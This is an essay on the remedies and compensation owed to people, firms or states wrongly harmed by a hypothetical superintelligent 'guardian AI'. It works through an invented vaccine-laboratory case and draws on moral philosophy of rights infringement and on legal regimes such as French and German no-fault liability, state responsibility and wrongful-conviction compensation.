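# Remedies and compensation for people wrongly harmed by a guardian AI

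## What a guardian AI is and how its mistakes could harm people

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human, with authority to prevent a limited class of catastrophes and otherwise to leave people alone. It would act against an engineered plague, for example, but not against ordinary crime. Its two main tools would be blocks and sanctions. A block stops someone from doing something, such as starting a DNA synthesiser or sending a shipment out of a warehouse. A sanction is a continuing burden, such as frozen bank accounts or loss of access to computing. The guardian's operator is the company, state, international organisation or other body that runs it and answers for it.

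Nobody has built a guardian AI yet, so it has no victims. What it would owe a person, firm or state that it harmed by mistake is a question for moral philosophy and law. The useful evidence comes from existing powerful protectors and enforcers, including the United Nations, the authorities that keep sanctions lists, border agencies and criminal courts. All of them sometimes hurt the wrong person. Some also have immunity from suit, which stops courts from hearing even valid claims against them. In other fields, no-fault funds pay people for a defined kind of harm regardless of who was to blame. Remedying mistakes would be harder with a guardian AI, because it would act on predictions of things nobody has done yet.

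### Where the idea comes from

An early version is the "Sysop" (system operator). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2001) describes it as a superintelligence that serves as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and calls it a "living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would do whatever the inhabitants ask unless the request breaks certain rules of citizenship. For example, it would not kill someone for you, give you more than your share of resources, or upgrade another person's mind against their will.

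Yudkowsky had two reasons for thinking that a benevolent AI would set up something like this. Suppose many superintelligences arise, each with its maker's idea of the good. Sooner or later one of them is an aggressor, and it overruns everyone who is not already behind another superintelligence's defences; he compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. Now suppose instead that defences always beat attacks. Then a ruler could seal off a community, fill it with captive minds and torture them, and no outsider could get in. A single underlying system removes both dangers, and in his picture most people would hardly notice it. People could use their own share of matter as they pleased, but a man who set about building a laser to fire at his neighbour's home would get an "illegal operation" error. That is a block in its purest form. (Yudkowsky has moved a long way since: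 a blog post that recalls an early talk of his on the Sysop, *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), describes him as now urging a global ban on superintelligence.)

The "AI Nanny" is more modest. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Ben Goertzel imagined a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its instructions include preventing the development of technologies that would threaten its other goals and handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Its purpose, restated in his journal paper *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), is to delay the singularity, when machines far more intelligent than humans begin to transform the world, until people understand how to make it go well. Goertzel thought a Nanny would be much easier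 to build than a superintelligence that stays benevolent as it rewrites itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed, arguing that a safe Nanny requires a solution to most, if not all, of the same problems, according to the summary in LessWrong's *Nanny AI*. If they are right, an operator who switched on a Nanny as a quick stopgap would be running a system whose faults nobody fully understood.

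The third source, Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is more about policing and less about AI than the others. Bostrom asked what would happen if somebody discovered a very easy way to cause mass destruction with widely available materials. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it and that no threat of punishment would deter them. States would then have to catch people while they were still preparing. He illustrated this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation, send a drone or a police unit, and in a small fraction of cases order an arrest. He calculated that watching the whole world would cost about US$140 per person a year, less than 1 per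 cent of world economic output.

None of the three fits the definition of a guardian AI exactly. The Sysop also grants wishes, the Nanny has orders to abolish disease and scarcity, and in the Panopticon a person makes the final decision. But in all three, a system watches, predicts that someone is about to do something terrible, and steps in to prevent it. The idea still appears in recent work such as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which includes a short scenario, set in the 2030s or later, in which a superhuman AI is assigned to run a global monitoring regime to prevent the development of dangerous AI systems.

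### What the proposals offer someone who is wrongly stopped

By way of redress, nothing. The proposals differ, though, in how close they come to seeing the problem.

Yudkowsky's account of the Sysop, in the section on the scenario and in the book's glossary, covers only correct refusals. In his example, a man who really is building a laser gets an error message. A man building a telescope would presumably get the same message if the Sysop mistook it for a laser, and Yudkowsky does not say there what the man could do next. This omission is odd because everyone alive at the start of the scenario can claim a six-billionth share of the Solar System as property, so a mistaken refusal would infringe a right that the scheme itself grants. Yudkowsky did worry about AI error in general, and in one worked example a self-improving AI stops improving itself and calls its programmers once it has made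 50,000 unreviewed changes. That safeguard is meant for a guardian with bad goals and does little for a person misjudged by a guardian with good ones.

The Nanny's standing orders include a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance, but a majority may be content to see one suspicious laboratory closed. The Nanny must also keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals, but it can understand its goals perfectly and still get a fact wrong, such as what is in a particular freezer. Goertzel's 2011 essay has no provision for that kind of error. The nearest he came was his one-word answer, "Oops," to a critic who asked what would happen if somebody spotted a fatal flaw in the whole approach just after the launch, too late to undo it.

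Bostrom wrote that a frightened state might try extreme measures, such as jailing anyone whom unreliable indicators gave more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. After a few cities had been lost, he expected, the public would probably support jailing "a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter", though he did not recommend the policy. In a note he added a milder version, which would only bar people under such weak suspicion from the equipment and materials they would need. In the Panopticon, the officer can ask for an explanation before doing anything worse, and other people and software watch the officers for abuse. An honest mistake is not abuse, however, and his discussion of preventive policing contains no release procedure, apology or payment for the innocent people jailed. He warned readers that he would say almost nothing about the downsides of such powers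 because they were already well known. Those he did list, such as despots who become impossible to overthrow and a world government guided by a bad ideology, are mostly dangers to whole societies.

The subject understandably did not come up, because all three men were arguing about whether civilisation survives, and one firm's lost contract is small by comparison. But Bostrom's figures show why it cannot be left as a detail. Suppose a guardian's probabilities are exactly right, so that of every 100 people it gives a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter, one is a plotter. If it acts against all 100, it harms 99 innocent people without malfunctioning. A more intelligent guardian would put fewer people in that doubtful group, but it could not empty the group as long as it acts on chances well short of certainty. The monitoring regime in the 2025 scenario also needs "substantial trust and political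 buy-in" to exist, and it would probably have trouble keeping either if it regularly ruined innocent people and offered them nothing.

### The vaccine laboratory

An invented case helps separate the harms. A guardian AI wrongly predicts that a vaccine laboratory is making a weapon, so it stops the laboratory's work and freezes its accounts for 90 days. During that time, the laboratory wastes €600,000 on running costs and loses a 60% chance of a contract that would have brought in €2 million in profit. Its director is also publicly named as a suspect.

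The example uses a vaccine laboratory because its legitimate work with pathogens can be hard to distinguish from dangerous preparations. Bostrom pointed out that interception depends partly on whether such preparations look different from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. The example does not specify how strong the evidence looked when the guardian acted or who the operator is, and both can affect what the laboratory should receive.

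A mistaken block stops a lawful act, so the person loses the act itself and whatever would have followed from it. Some blocks cause almost no loss, because the person can do the same thing an hour later. Others cause lasting loss because of their timing. The laboratory can restart its experiments on day 91, but it has lost its chance at the contract.

The harm from a sanction grows the longer it lasts. If the running costs are spread evenly, the laboratory wastes about €6,700 a day, so its total loss depends mostly on how quickly somebody finds the mistake. A freeze also makes the mistake harder to fix, because a firm that cannot reach its money will struggle to pay the lawyers and experts who might prove it innocent. Bostrom's two measures against weak suspects, prison and exclusion from equipment, would both be sanctions in this sense, and he set no time limit on either.

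Public suspicion is different because other people do most of the harm. A bank closes the director's personal account, a university withdraws an invitation, and the neighbours talk. This can continue after the guardian lifts its measures. A good record would make things worse, because people who know that the guardian is nearly always right about facts will assume that it is right about the director. They may not know that it acts on a 1 per cent chance, which means the director is very probably innocent.

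A guardian's mistakes can also harm third parties. Suppliers go unpaid while the accounts are frozen. Patients may wait longer for a vaccine, and if some of them fall ill, it will be difficult to show that the delay was the cause. Many of these people will not find out that a mistake harmed them. Bostrom noted that people who believe they are always on the record may become more guarded and conventional. A guardian's mistakes could have that effect on staff at any laboratory who read about this one. That loss would belong to nobody in particular, so it is hard to imagine who would bring the claim.

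### Appeal, remedy and the forms of reparation

When the guardian gets it wrong, the laboratory will want both an appeal, which is a request to change the decision, and a remedy, which puts right what the decision has already done. If the laboratory appeals and wins on day 10, it avoids 80 days of waste, roughly €533,000, which is a strong argument for fast appeals. But it does not recover the €67,000 or so already lost, and anyone who read the first announcement and missed the second will still suspect the director. An operator might also pay for the losses so far but keep the accounts frozen. The need to treat appeals and remedies separately is clearest for the suppliers, who have lost money but may have nothing to appeal against because the guardian made no decision about them.

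The few protections in the original proposals all concern the guardian's decisions. The Panopticon's officer asks for an explanation before acting, and the Nanny considers objections from people who think it has misread its goals. These protections might prevent or shorten a wrong, but they don't repair the harm it has done.

The clearest vocabulary for repair comes from the law between states. Reparation means everything owed to repair a wrong, and money is only one form of it. The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require a state that breaks international law and causes injury to make full reparation through restitution, compensation and satisfaction, "either singly or in combination". The United Nations commentary on the articles adds that these are ways of carrying out one duty, not separate duties. The articles were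 written for states and would not apply to a private company running a guardian merely because the company was powerful. The terms are still useful because each applies to a different part of what went wrong at the laboratory.

Restitution puts the injured party back in the position it held before the wrong, which here means releasing the accounts and letting the work resume. Compensation is money for the loss that restitution does not repair, most obviously the wasted running costs. Satisfaction is an acknowledgement, an apology or a formal finding that a wrong was done. For the director, a public statement that there was never a weapon may matter more than money.

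Compensation depends on the kind of damage. Material damage is loss that can be measured in money, such as lost profit or added cost. The €600,000 is material damage, and so is the loss of the contract, although the laboratory never had more than a 60% chance of winning it. Non-material damage is harm that has no market price, such as distress or a lost reputation, so a court has to use its judgement to set the sum. The director's claim is mostly for non-material damage.

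## Whether compensation is owed for harm done with good reason

When the laboratory asks for money, the operator can answer that the evidence looked strong, that the suspected weapon could have killed millions of people, and that any sensible guardian would have stepped in. It can say that it regrets the result but took proper care, and in most legal systems someone who causes harm despite taking proper care usually pays nothing.

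The best argument for compensating the laboratory is consistent with all of that. A guardian may act on good evidence, but good evidence sometimes misleads, and then an innocent person is harmed. Everyone else gains from the guardian's protection, so they owe that person something. The argument doesn't depend on the guardian having been careless, which matters because a superintelligent guardian would probably be unlucky far more often than careless. The hardest step to defend is that people owe something because they gained, and most of the philosophical writing on the subject is about people who take something in an emergency and then have to decide whether to pay for it.

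### The cabin and the dock

The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1977) supplied the standard example in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*. A blizzard catches a hiker in the mountains. He finds a locked cabin, smashes a window, and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone agrees that he may do this and that he should pay for it afterwards. Feinberg compared the payment to settling a debt or returning something borrowed. He thought that if the owner had no right to keep strangers out during a blizzard, the hiker might feel sympathy for the owner or send him a gift, but could hardly have a duty to compensate him.

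Feinberg was using Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. You infringe a person's right when you do something they have a right that you not do. You violate it only if you also act wrongly. In *Self-Defense and Rights*, Thomson (1977) describes a child who will die without protein and a rich neighbour who is away for the weekend and keeps steaks in a locked freezer on the porch. Breaking into the freezer to feed the child infringes the neighbour's right without violating it. In her view, the duty to pay for the steak and the damaged freezer shows conclusively that there was a right to infringe. The same reasoning gives the laboratory a claim to compensation, because it still has a right to carry on lawful work and spend its own money even when the guardian has an excellent reason to infringe that right.

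A court had reached a similar result long before, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (Supreme Court of Minnesota, 1910). On 27 November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm brought winds of fifty miles an hour. No tug would come out, so the crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they failed, while the waves threw the hull against the timbers. A jury put the damage at $500. The court found that the crew had shown good judgement and prudent seamanship, but it still made the shipowner pay because they had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. The owner would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, because the crew would have had no choice in the matter. A guardian that freezes a laboratory's accounts does make a choice, as the crew of the *Reynolds* did.

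Two judges dissented because they thought that damage nobody could have prevented with due care was an inevitable accident, and that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms. This reasoning is weaker if applied to a guardian, whose operator could argue that a laboratory storing pathogens accepts the risk of suspicion. A dock owner can raise the mooring fee to cover the occasional storm, but the laboratory has no contract with the guardian and nobody to charge for the risk.

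George Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, argued that philosophers have read far too much into the case. The storm threatened a ship and not its crew, so the court did not need to decide what people owe when they damage property to save lives. Christie thinks they owe nothing and that most legal authority supports this view. Since a guardian exists to save lives, his rule might excuse its operator from paying any compensation. But the rule suits a lone rescuer better than an institution, because a rescuer who expects a large bill may hesitate at the wrong moment, while an operator can budget for its mistakes years ahead.

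The *Vincent* judges also set aside cases in which the property is itself the source of the danger and somebody has to destroy it for that reason. The laboratory's case comes close to this exception because the guardian believed that the laboratory was making weapons. A real weapons laboratory would fall under the exception, and few people would want to pay its owners.

### When there was no danger

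The hiker would have frozen and the *Reynolds* might have been wrecked, but the vaccine laboratory never had a weapon. The guardian's reason was good only in the sense that a careful observer with the same evidence would have believed the same thing, and such a reason may not make an act right.

Jesse Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, discusses a case much closer to the laboratory's. A woman has an identical twin who is a notorious mass murderer and, unknown to her, is on a killing spree. Her car breaks down, and she approaches a stranger for help. The stranger has seen the twin's picture on the news and knocks her unconscious before she can speak. Nobody could blame the stranger, but the woman has done nothing to lose her right not to be attacked. Spafford concludes that the stranger wronged her blamelessly. Some philosophers would disagree,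 because they think an act is permissible if the evidence supports it. If Spafford is right, the operator has an excuse but no justification. It wronged the victim even though it can't be blamed, and an excuse is a poor reason to leave the victim uncompensated.

Yet Spafford uses the case to argue that the stranger should not have to pay the full cost either, because that seems unfair to someone who followed the evidence conscientiously. He reports the philosopher Renée Jorgensen's reply that somebody has to bear the cost, and that leaving it with the victim, who chose nothing, would be even less fair. Jorgensen adds that misleading evidence may keep pointing to the same people, so a few unlucky people would suffer repeated losses if victims had to bear their own. Vaccine laboratories would be in that position under a guardian, because their ordinary work looks suspicious.

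Spafford thinks this reply overlooks that the loss could be shared. He relies on luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others unless their own choices account for it. If one person among *n* otherwise equal people suffers a loss of *x* through bad luck, each of them, including the person who suffered it, should end up worse off by *x*/*n*.

Thomson had come to a similar conclusion from the other side of the debate. In *Some Ruminations on Rights*, she considered a child who needs a drug that someone keeps in a locked box. She held that the people who break in must pay the owner some of the cost, though perhaps not all of it. Everyone should share the burden of saving the child, so the payment need only reduce the owner's loss until it is no bigger than anyone else's. For that reason she preferred not to call it compensation.

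Equal sharing gives the owner only half when there are two people in the story, but it gives a guardian's victim almost everything because many more people can share the loss. If eight billion people share the laboratory's €600,000 in wasted running costs, each of them, including the laboratory's director, bears less than a hundredth of a cent. Compensating 99 innocent laboratories for the same loss would cost each person less than one cent. So if the operator can spread the cost widely enough, the philosophers' disagreement about whether to pay all of the loss or a fair part of it makes almost no difference to what the laboratory should receive.

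The absence of a weapon also creates a problem for the argument's claim that everyone else gained, because stopping this laboratory made nobody safer. Any gain came from the guardian's general practice of stopping laboratories that look like this one. At Bostrom's 1 per cent threshold, the guardian can catch one plotter only by also stopping 99 innocent people. Their losses are part of what it takes to prevent the attack, so the people it would have killed benefit from those losses.

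Stopping the attack may have saved the laboratory's staff too, so an operator could argue that their safety has already compensated them. But everyone else got the same safety without losing 90 days' work, so this benefit justifies leaving the laboratory with only its own tiny share of the loss.

### The objection that a justified act leaves no debt

Some philosophers doubt that compensation is owed when the guardian's act was fully justified. They argue that if the hiker did nothing wrong by breaking into the cabin, the owner had no right to keep the hiker out during the blizzard, and people do not normally owe compensation for doing what nobody had a right to stop. An operator could make the same argument about a freeze that it was right to impose.

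Phillip Montague, writing in 1984 and 1988, was the best-known sceptic. He held that the owner has only a prima facie right, a claim that counts for something but can lose to a stronger one, and he doubted that people in the hiker's position owe compensation. He did think that taking someone's food had a moral downside, and that his view could explain this better than its rivals. An operator who followed him might sincerely apologise to the director but pay the laboratory nothing. Two critics answered him in 1985, and Spafford lists one of the replies, Nancy Davis's *Rights, permission, and compensation*, among the works that defend a duty to pay.

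Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, took an even stricter view of rights, arguing that a permissible act never infringes one because every right has exceptions built into it. The cabin owner has a right that people stay out except in emergencies such as this one. Shafer-Landau still thought that the hiker very likely owes something. A driver who fills up at a petrol station owes the owner money without having infringed anybody's rights, so debts must have other sources as well. One possible source is the bad consequences of generally letting people take things without paying. If that is correct, the laboratory could have a claim even if none of its rights were infringed.

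Shafer-Landau also showed that an infringement alone does not create a debt. If you run across someone's lawn to save a child from drowning next door, you have trespassed but owe nothing, apparently because the owner suffered no real loss. The same goes for a guardian's smallest mistakes. If it stops a DNA synthesiser for an hour and the owner runs the job after lunch, an explanation is probably enough.

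On some views, an act can also be permissible even though compensation is owed for it. *Explaining Compensatory Duties* (2010) traces certain debts to a single duty either not to harm people or to compensate them for the harm. Someone who causes harm and then pays has complied with that duty, so the act was permissible even though the payment was owed. Thomson considered something similar in the case of the locked box. Perhaps the owner has a right that nobody break in and take the drug without later paying at least part of the cost. Rescuers would then violate that right only if they refused to pay.

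If duties of this kind exist, the operator was permitted to freeze the accounts only on the condition that it pay compensation. Payment is therefore an obligation rather than a kindness, and refusing to pay would make the otherwise justified freeze wrongful.

A different difficulty comes from a case in Thomson's own *Self-Defense and Rights*, in which the driver of a runaway trolley steers it away from five workers and kills one on another track. Thomson did not suppose that the driver had to compensate the dead man's heirs. This case resembles a guardian's work more than the cabin case does, because the driver, unlike the hiker, is protecting other people. But it covers only the driver, who gained nothing, and leaves open what the five survivors might owe. A volunteer who ran a guardian at a personal loss could perhaps compare himself to the driver, but a company that charges for protection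 could not, nor could a state acting for the people it protects.

### Nozick's principle of compensation

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends strong property rights and a very small state, but it also supports claims for compensation over public safety measures. Nozick was worried about acts that might hurt other people but probably won't. Allowing all of them would leave people living in fear, while banning all of them would take away much of ordinary life. He proposed letting people forbid dangerous acts to protect themselves, as long as they compensate anyone the ban disadvantages.

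His example was a driver with epilepsy who might never have a seizure at the wheel. Under the principle, other people are allowed to keep him off the road, but because driving is a normal part of life, they have to compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying the extra cost of taxis. They owe him compensation even if they judged the risk perfectly.

Nozick argued that your right to forbid an act may depend on your compensating the person you forbid. He was answering critics he expected to say that either you have a right to forbid the act and owe nothing, or you have no such right and should stop forbidding it. His argument has the same structure as the duty either to avoid harming people or to compensate them, and he made it a decade before Montague's articles.

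Later in the book he discussed people whom a society restrains because it predicts that they will commit crimes, which is very close to a guardian's job. Compensating them would be expensive. He imagined housing them in a fenced and guarded area with resort hotels and recreational facilities. If the public had to pay for this, it would want to be fairly sure of its prediction before it detained anyone.

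The vaccine laboratory fits the principle well. Research is its ordinary business, other laboratories can still do research, and the guardian stopped the laboratory because of something it might do. The principle is broader than this case requires, since it could also cover a firm that the guardian correctly judged to be dangerous because, despite its honest aims, its freezers leaked, at least if the firm could not afford safer ones.

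Nozick excluded people who want to do something like playing Russian roulette on unwilling strangers, since a ban on that takes away no important part of a normal life. A real plotter would get nothing for the same reason. Other gaps in the principle matter more to innocent people. It compensates for disadvantages compared with a normal situation, not for every euro lost, so it might cover the laboratory's wasted costs but not the whole profit on an unusually good contract. It does not cover the suppliers, because the guardian did not forbid them to do anything. It may not cover the damage to the director's reputation either, since that came from a public accusation and would have happened even without a ban.

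The principle also places the debt on those who impose the ban to make themselves safer. Nozick rejected the idea that receiving a benefit is enough to create a debt. He argued that if your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street, you don't have to give up a day to run it merely because you have enjoyed listening. This is a problem for the argument from everyone's gain, because people who never asked for a guardian have only gained from it. Voters who set one up through their government do owe the laboratory something, since they also imposed its bans. If a company switched on a guardian without asking anybody, the company alone would have to pay for the guardian's mistakes.

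### Where the law pays and where it refuses

French administrative law comes close to accepting the argument for the laboratory. Its courts sometimes make the state pay without fault, on the principle that citizens should bear public burdens equally. In the *Couitéas* case of 1923, a landowner in Tunisia had a court order to remove the people living on his land, but the French government refused to send troops to enforce it because it feared serious unrest. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the refusal was lawful but that the landowner should not bear the whole burden of keeping the peace. In *La Fleurette* in 1938, it applied the principle to legislation, after a law protecting the dairy trade had forced a company to stop making a cream substitute. The loss must be serious, and it must also be "special", meaning that it falls on one person or a small group.

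The German version goes back to a Prussian code of 1794, which required the state to compensate people who had to sacrifice their rights for the common good. In 1953 the Federal Court of Justice applied the idea to a vaccine injury, and many countries now have special schemes for such injuries. German police law is even closer to the guardian's situation and offers a strong precedent for the vaccine laboratory. Since the early 1990s the same court has allowed compensation for people whom the authorities reasonably but mistakenly treated as a danger, if those people were not responsible for the misleading appearances.

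But German law requires the sacrifice to be special. In March 2022 the Federal Court of Justice refused to compensate the owner of a hotel and restaurant that the authorities had closed in the first Covid lockdown. It held that losses on that scale were a matter for the legislature. By that reasoning, a guardian AI that closed one laboratory by mistake would be more likely to owe compensation than one that mistakenly closed every laboratory in the country for a month, even though the second mistake would do far more damage. This result is easier to defend as a limit on what courts can manage than as fair.

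The EU's highest court was less generous in *FIAMM* (2008). The EU had kept banana import rules that broke World Trade Organization law, and the United States, with the organisation's permission, retaliated with 100 per cent duties on unrelated European goods. These included batteries made by FIAMM and spectacle cases made by another company, Fedon. A lower court accepted that the EU could in principle owe money for lawful conduct that caused unusual and special damage, but thought that exporters have to expect this kind of retaliation. The Court of Justice then rejected the principle for legislation, because it found no agreement among the member states' legal systems that governments should pay for harm caused by lawful legislation. It left a narrow exception for measures that disproportionately destroy the substance of a property right, perhaps because they provide no compensation. The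 ruling would not automatically defeat the laboratory's claim, since a freeze on one firm's accounts is not legislation, but a claimant in an EU court could not simply ask the judges to apply the French or German rule.

International law expressly leaves this question open between states. A state can sometimes excuse a breach by pleading necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril and no other way to protect an essential interest. Under Article 27(b) of the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, a successful plea does not settle "the question of compensation for any material loss". The article does not specify when compensation is due, and because it covers only material loss, it would not help the director recover for distress or a damaged name. The official commentary leaves the details for the states concerned to agree. That is sometimes realistic, as when Hungary pleaded necessity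 in a dispute with Slovakia over dams on the Danube and accepted that it would have to compensate Slovakia even if the plea succeeded.

It works less well when the injured party is a company, as Argentina's financial crisis of 2001 and 2002 showed. Foreign investors brought claims over the government's emergency measures, and Argentina pleaded necessity. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, sets out how the tribunals divided:

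| Case | Year of the decision | Was it necessity? | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | 2005 | No | Full |
| LG&E | 2006 | Yes | Left open |
| Sempra | 2007 | No | Full |
| Continental Casualty | 2008 | Yes | Left open |
| El Paso | 2011 | No | Full |

The contrast is sharpest between CMS and LG&E, which had both invested in Argentine gas companies. The CMS tribunal added that even a successful plea of necessity would not have removed the duty to compensate. The LG&E tribunal observed that Article 27 did not settle the matter, then made LG&E bear its own losses for the period of necessity. The two companies therefore got opposite answers, in the same crisis, on whether necessity removes the duty to compensate, which is what an operator would most want to know.

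The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the articles, may now return to this question. It began work on compensation in 2025, and its *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (2026) lists the project as work in progress. Chile has proposed that the project include Article 27(b). Oyarzábal, an Argentine member of the Commission, supported the proposal in July 2026 and asked for clear conditions under which a duty to compensate arises. He also wants the project to cover international organisations, and compensation for individuals as well as states, which would make it much more useful to the victims of a guardian. He suggested that the Commission might also consider whether a legitimate public purpose should affect the amount, which would help the operator. Protecting humanity from an engineered plague is a highly legitimate purpose,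 so a discount of that kind could leave the laboratory with very little. For now, a state whose guardian froze a foreign laboratory's accounts could successfully plead necessity and still not know whether it had to pay compensation.

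## Which mistakes give a right to payment

An operator that agrees to pay for harm it caused when it had good reason to act must still decide who qualifies. "People the guardian harmed by mistake" covers several situations, and in one of them neither the operator nor the victim may ever learn that there was a mistake. Criminal justice has long faced this problem, because courts and police regularly lock up people who turn out to be innocent. Legal systems disagree sharply about which of these people to pay.

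### Wrong facts, false predictions and excessive measures

A guardian can get a fact wrong. It may mistake a vaccine strain in a freezer for a dangerous virus, or confuse one scientist with another of the same name. The British Post Office made this kind of mistake when its accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls that did not exist. Hundreds of people who ran local branches were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting. In 2024 Parliament annulled the convictions and provided for compensation. The law professor Kent Roach (2025) discusses this remedy alongside the creation of the Court of Criminal Appeal in 1907. Once somebody suspects that a fact is wrong, it is usually possible to check. For example, an inspector can open the vaccine laboratory's freezers and see that there is no weapon.

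A false prediction is a mistake about what somebody would have done. Suppose a guardian has all its facts right about a researcher who has a pathogen, the equipment to modify it and a history of angry messages about humanity. The guardian estimates a 95% chance that he will release something within a year, and it bars him from every laboratory. He would have calmed down by the spring if left alone. The estimate may still have been sound, since a 95% chance means that about 5 in every 100 people like him would not act.

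An excessive measure is harsher than the danger required. For example, a laboratory's freezer may really be leaking, but the guardian freezes the firm's accounts for 90 days when sealing one room for five days would have been enough. The mistake is the extra 85 days, which would cost about €567,000 at the vaccine laboratory's rate. A measure can be excessive even if the person it harms really was plotting.

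False predictions are the hardest mistakes to discover because the block removes the evidence. Once the guardian has barred the researcher from the laboratory, a year without a release proves little, because he would have released nothing whether or not he had been dangerous. If he had not yet made up his mind, there may be no fact about what he would have done. The guardian's overall record is weak evidence for the same reason. A guardian that is right 95% of the time and one that is right half the time could both have a record of a century without an engineered plague.

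A court ruling once allowed researchers to measure this kind of error. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had unlawfully kept a prisoner in a hospital for the criminally insane after his sentence ended. The state then had to move nearly a thousand patients to ordinary hospitals, though it had considered them too dangerous to be there. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four years, and only about 3% ended up back in a secure hospital or in prison. The state had greatly overestimated the danger, and it would probably never have found out if it had been allowed to keep acting on its predictions.

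An operator could hardly repeat this experiment with people suspected of making a plague. It could instead check the guardian's forecasts about people the guardian left alone because they fell just short of the threshold for a block. That would produce an error rate, but it wouldn't identify the people the guardian had wrongly blocked.

### Bad conduct and bad results

Under a conduct test, the enforcer pays only if it broke the law or was seriously at fault. Under an outcome test, it pays if the person turns out not to be guilty, however careful everyone was. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds most of the world's states, contains both tests.

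Article 9(5) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives victims of unlawful arrest or detention an enforceable right to compensation, so the right depends on whether the authorities acted lawfully. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 2014 that an acquittal does not by itself make the earlier detention unlawful. Someone who spends a year in jail awaiting trial on strong but misleading evidence may therefore get nothing. EU institutions are similarly protected because they generally owe damages only for a "sufficiently serious breach" of the law.

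Article 14(6) bases the right to payment on the outcome, but it is narrow. It covers only people who were punished after a final conviction and whose conviction was later reversed, or who were pardoned, because a new fact "shows conclusively" that there has been a miscarriage of justice. The state owes nothing under it if an ordinary appeal succeeds before the conviction becomes final, or if the person was to blame for the fact not coming out in time.

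Neither article would help a guardian's victims much. A freeze is not a conviction, and it is probably lawful if the guardian had legal authority and good evidence to impose it. The Covenant also protects only individuals, not companies, so the laboratory could not rely on it even if the director could.

Germany is far more generous about who qualifies. Its 1971 statute on compensation for prosecution measures (*Gesetz über die Entschädigung für Strafverfolgungsmaßnahmen*) normally requires the state to pay for damage from pre-trial detention if the court acquits the person or refuses to open a trial, or if prosecutors drop the case. The person does not have to prove their innocence or show that the police did anything wrong. The statute also covers searches, seizures, asset freezes and provisional bans on driving or practising a profession, which closely resemble a guardian's blocks and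 sanctions.

For all of these measures, the state compensates material damage if it exceeds €25. For detention it adds a fixed sum for non-material damage, currently €75 for each day or part of a day, or €6,750 for 90 days. BRAK (2026), the federal chamber of German lawyers, considers that amount long out of date. A justice ministry draft law published in July 2026 would raise it to €100, and to €150 a day after about six months. DAV (2026), the German Bar Association, regretted that the draft offers no free first consultation with a lawyer for people working out how much to claim. According to Neue Osnabrücker Zeitung's *Millionen Euro an Haftentschädigung seit 2019* (2026), the German states have wrongly jailed at least 2,618 people in recent years, though many states keep no data.

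If German prosecutors had frozen the vaccine laboratory's accounts by mistake, the laboratory could claim its financial losses once they dropped the case. The director would get nothing for distress or a damaged reputation, because the statute allows compensation for non-material damage only when a court has ordered someone's detention.

The statute also allows compensation for excessive measures. If a guilty person's final sentence is lighter than what they have already gone through, the court can award something for the difference where that is fair. People who brought the measure on themselves, deliberately or through gross negligence, get nothing, but refusing to answer questions does not by itself count against them. The angry researcher might lose his claim under this rule if he had posted detailed threats, even if he would never have carried them out. If a court later reopens the case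 against someone who has received compensation, the state can ask for the money back.

In England and Wales, the right to payment also depends on the outcome, but the former prisoner has to prove innocence. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Nealon and Hallam v. the United Kingdom* (2024) describes two men whom the government refused to compensate. Victor Nealon served more than 17 years for attempted rape after a trial that relied mainly on identification evidence. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction after a later analysis found an unknown man's DNA on the victim's clothes. Sam Hallam served more than seven years for murder before new evidence cast doubt on the two eyewitnesses against him. Since 2014, the government has paid only if a new fact shows beyond reasonable doubt that the person did not commit the offence. The DNA weakened the case against Nealon but did not meet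 that standard.

The two men argued that this test violated the presumption of innocence, and they lost by twelve votes to five. The majority reasoned that failing to prove your innocence is different from being found guilty, and it left states free to decide which miscarriages of justice deserve payment. The dissenting judges thought the test made people prove their innocence again after the law had already restored it. They also pointed out that few applicants succeed. Between 2017 and 2022, the government granted 13 of 346 applications, or less than 4%. At least 21 other European states do not require proof of innocence.

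Lord Brown made the best case for the strict rule in 2011, when the UK Supreme Court was interpreting an earlier version of the law. He accepted that a test of innocence would leave a few innocent people unpaid, but he preferred this to giving large sums to a considerable number of guilty ones. The majority, five of the nine judges, held that the state should also pay when new evidence so undermined the prosecution's case that no conviction could possibly be based on it. Parliament then moved the law back to something close to Lord Brown's position. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has since proposed a compromise that would require people to prove only that they are more likely than not to be innocent.

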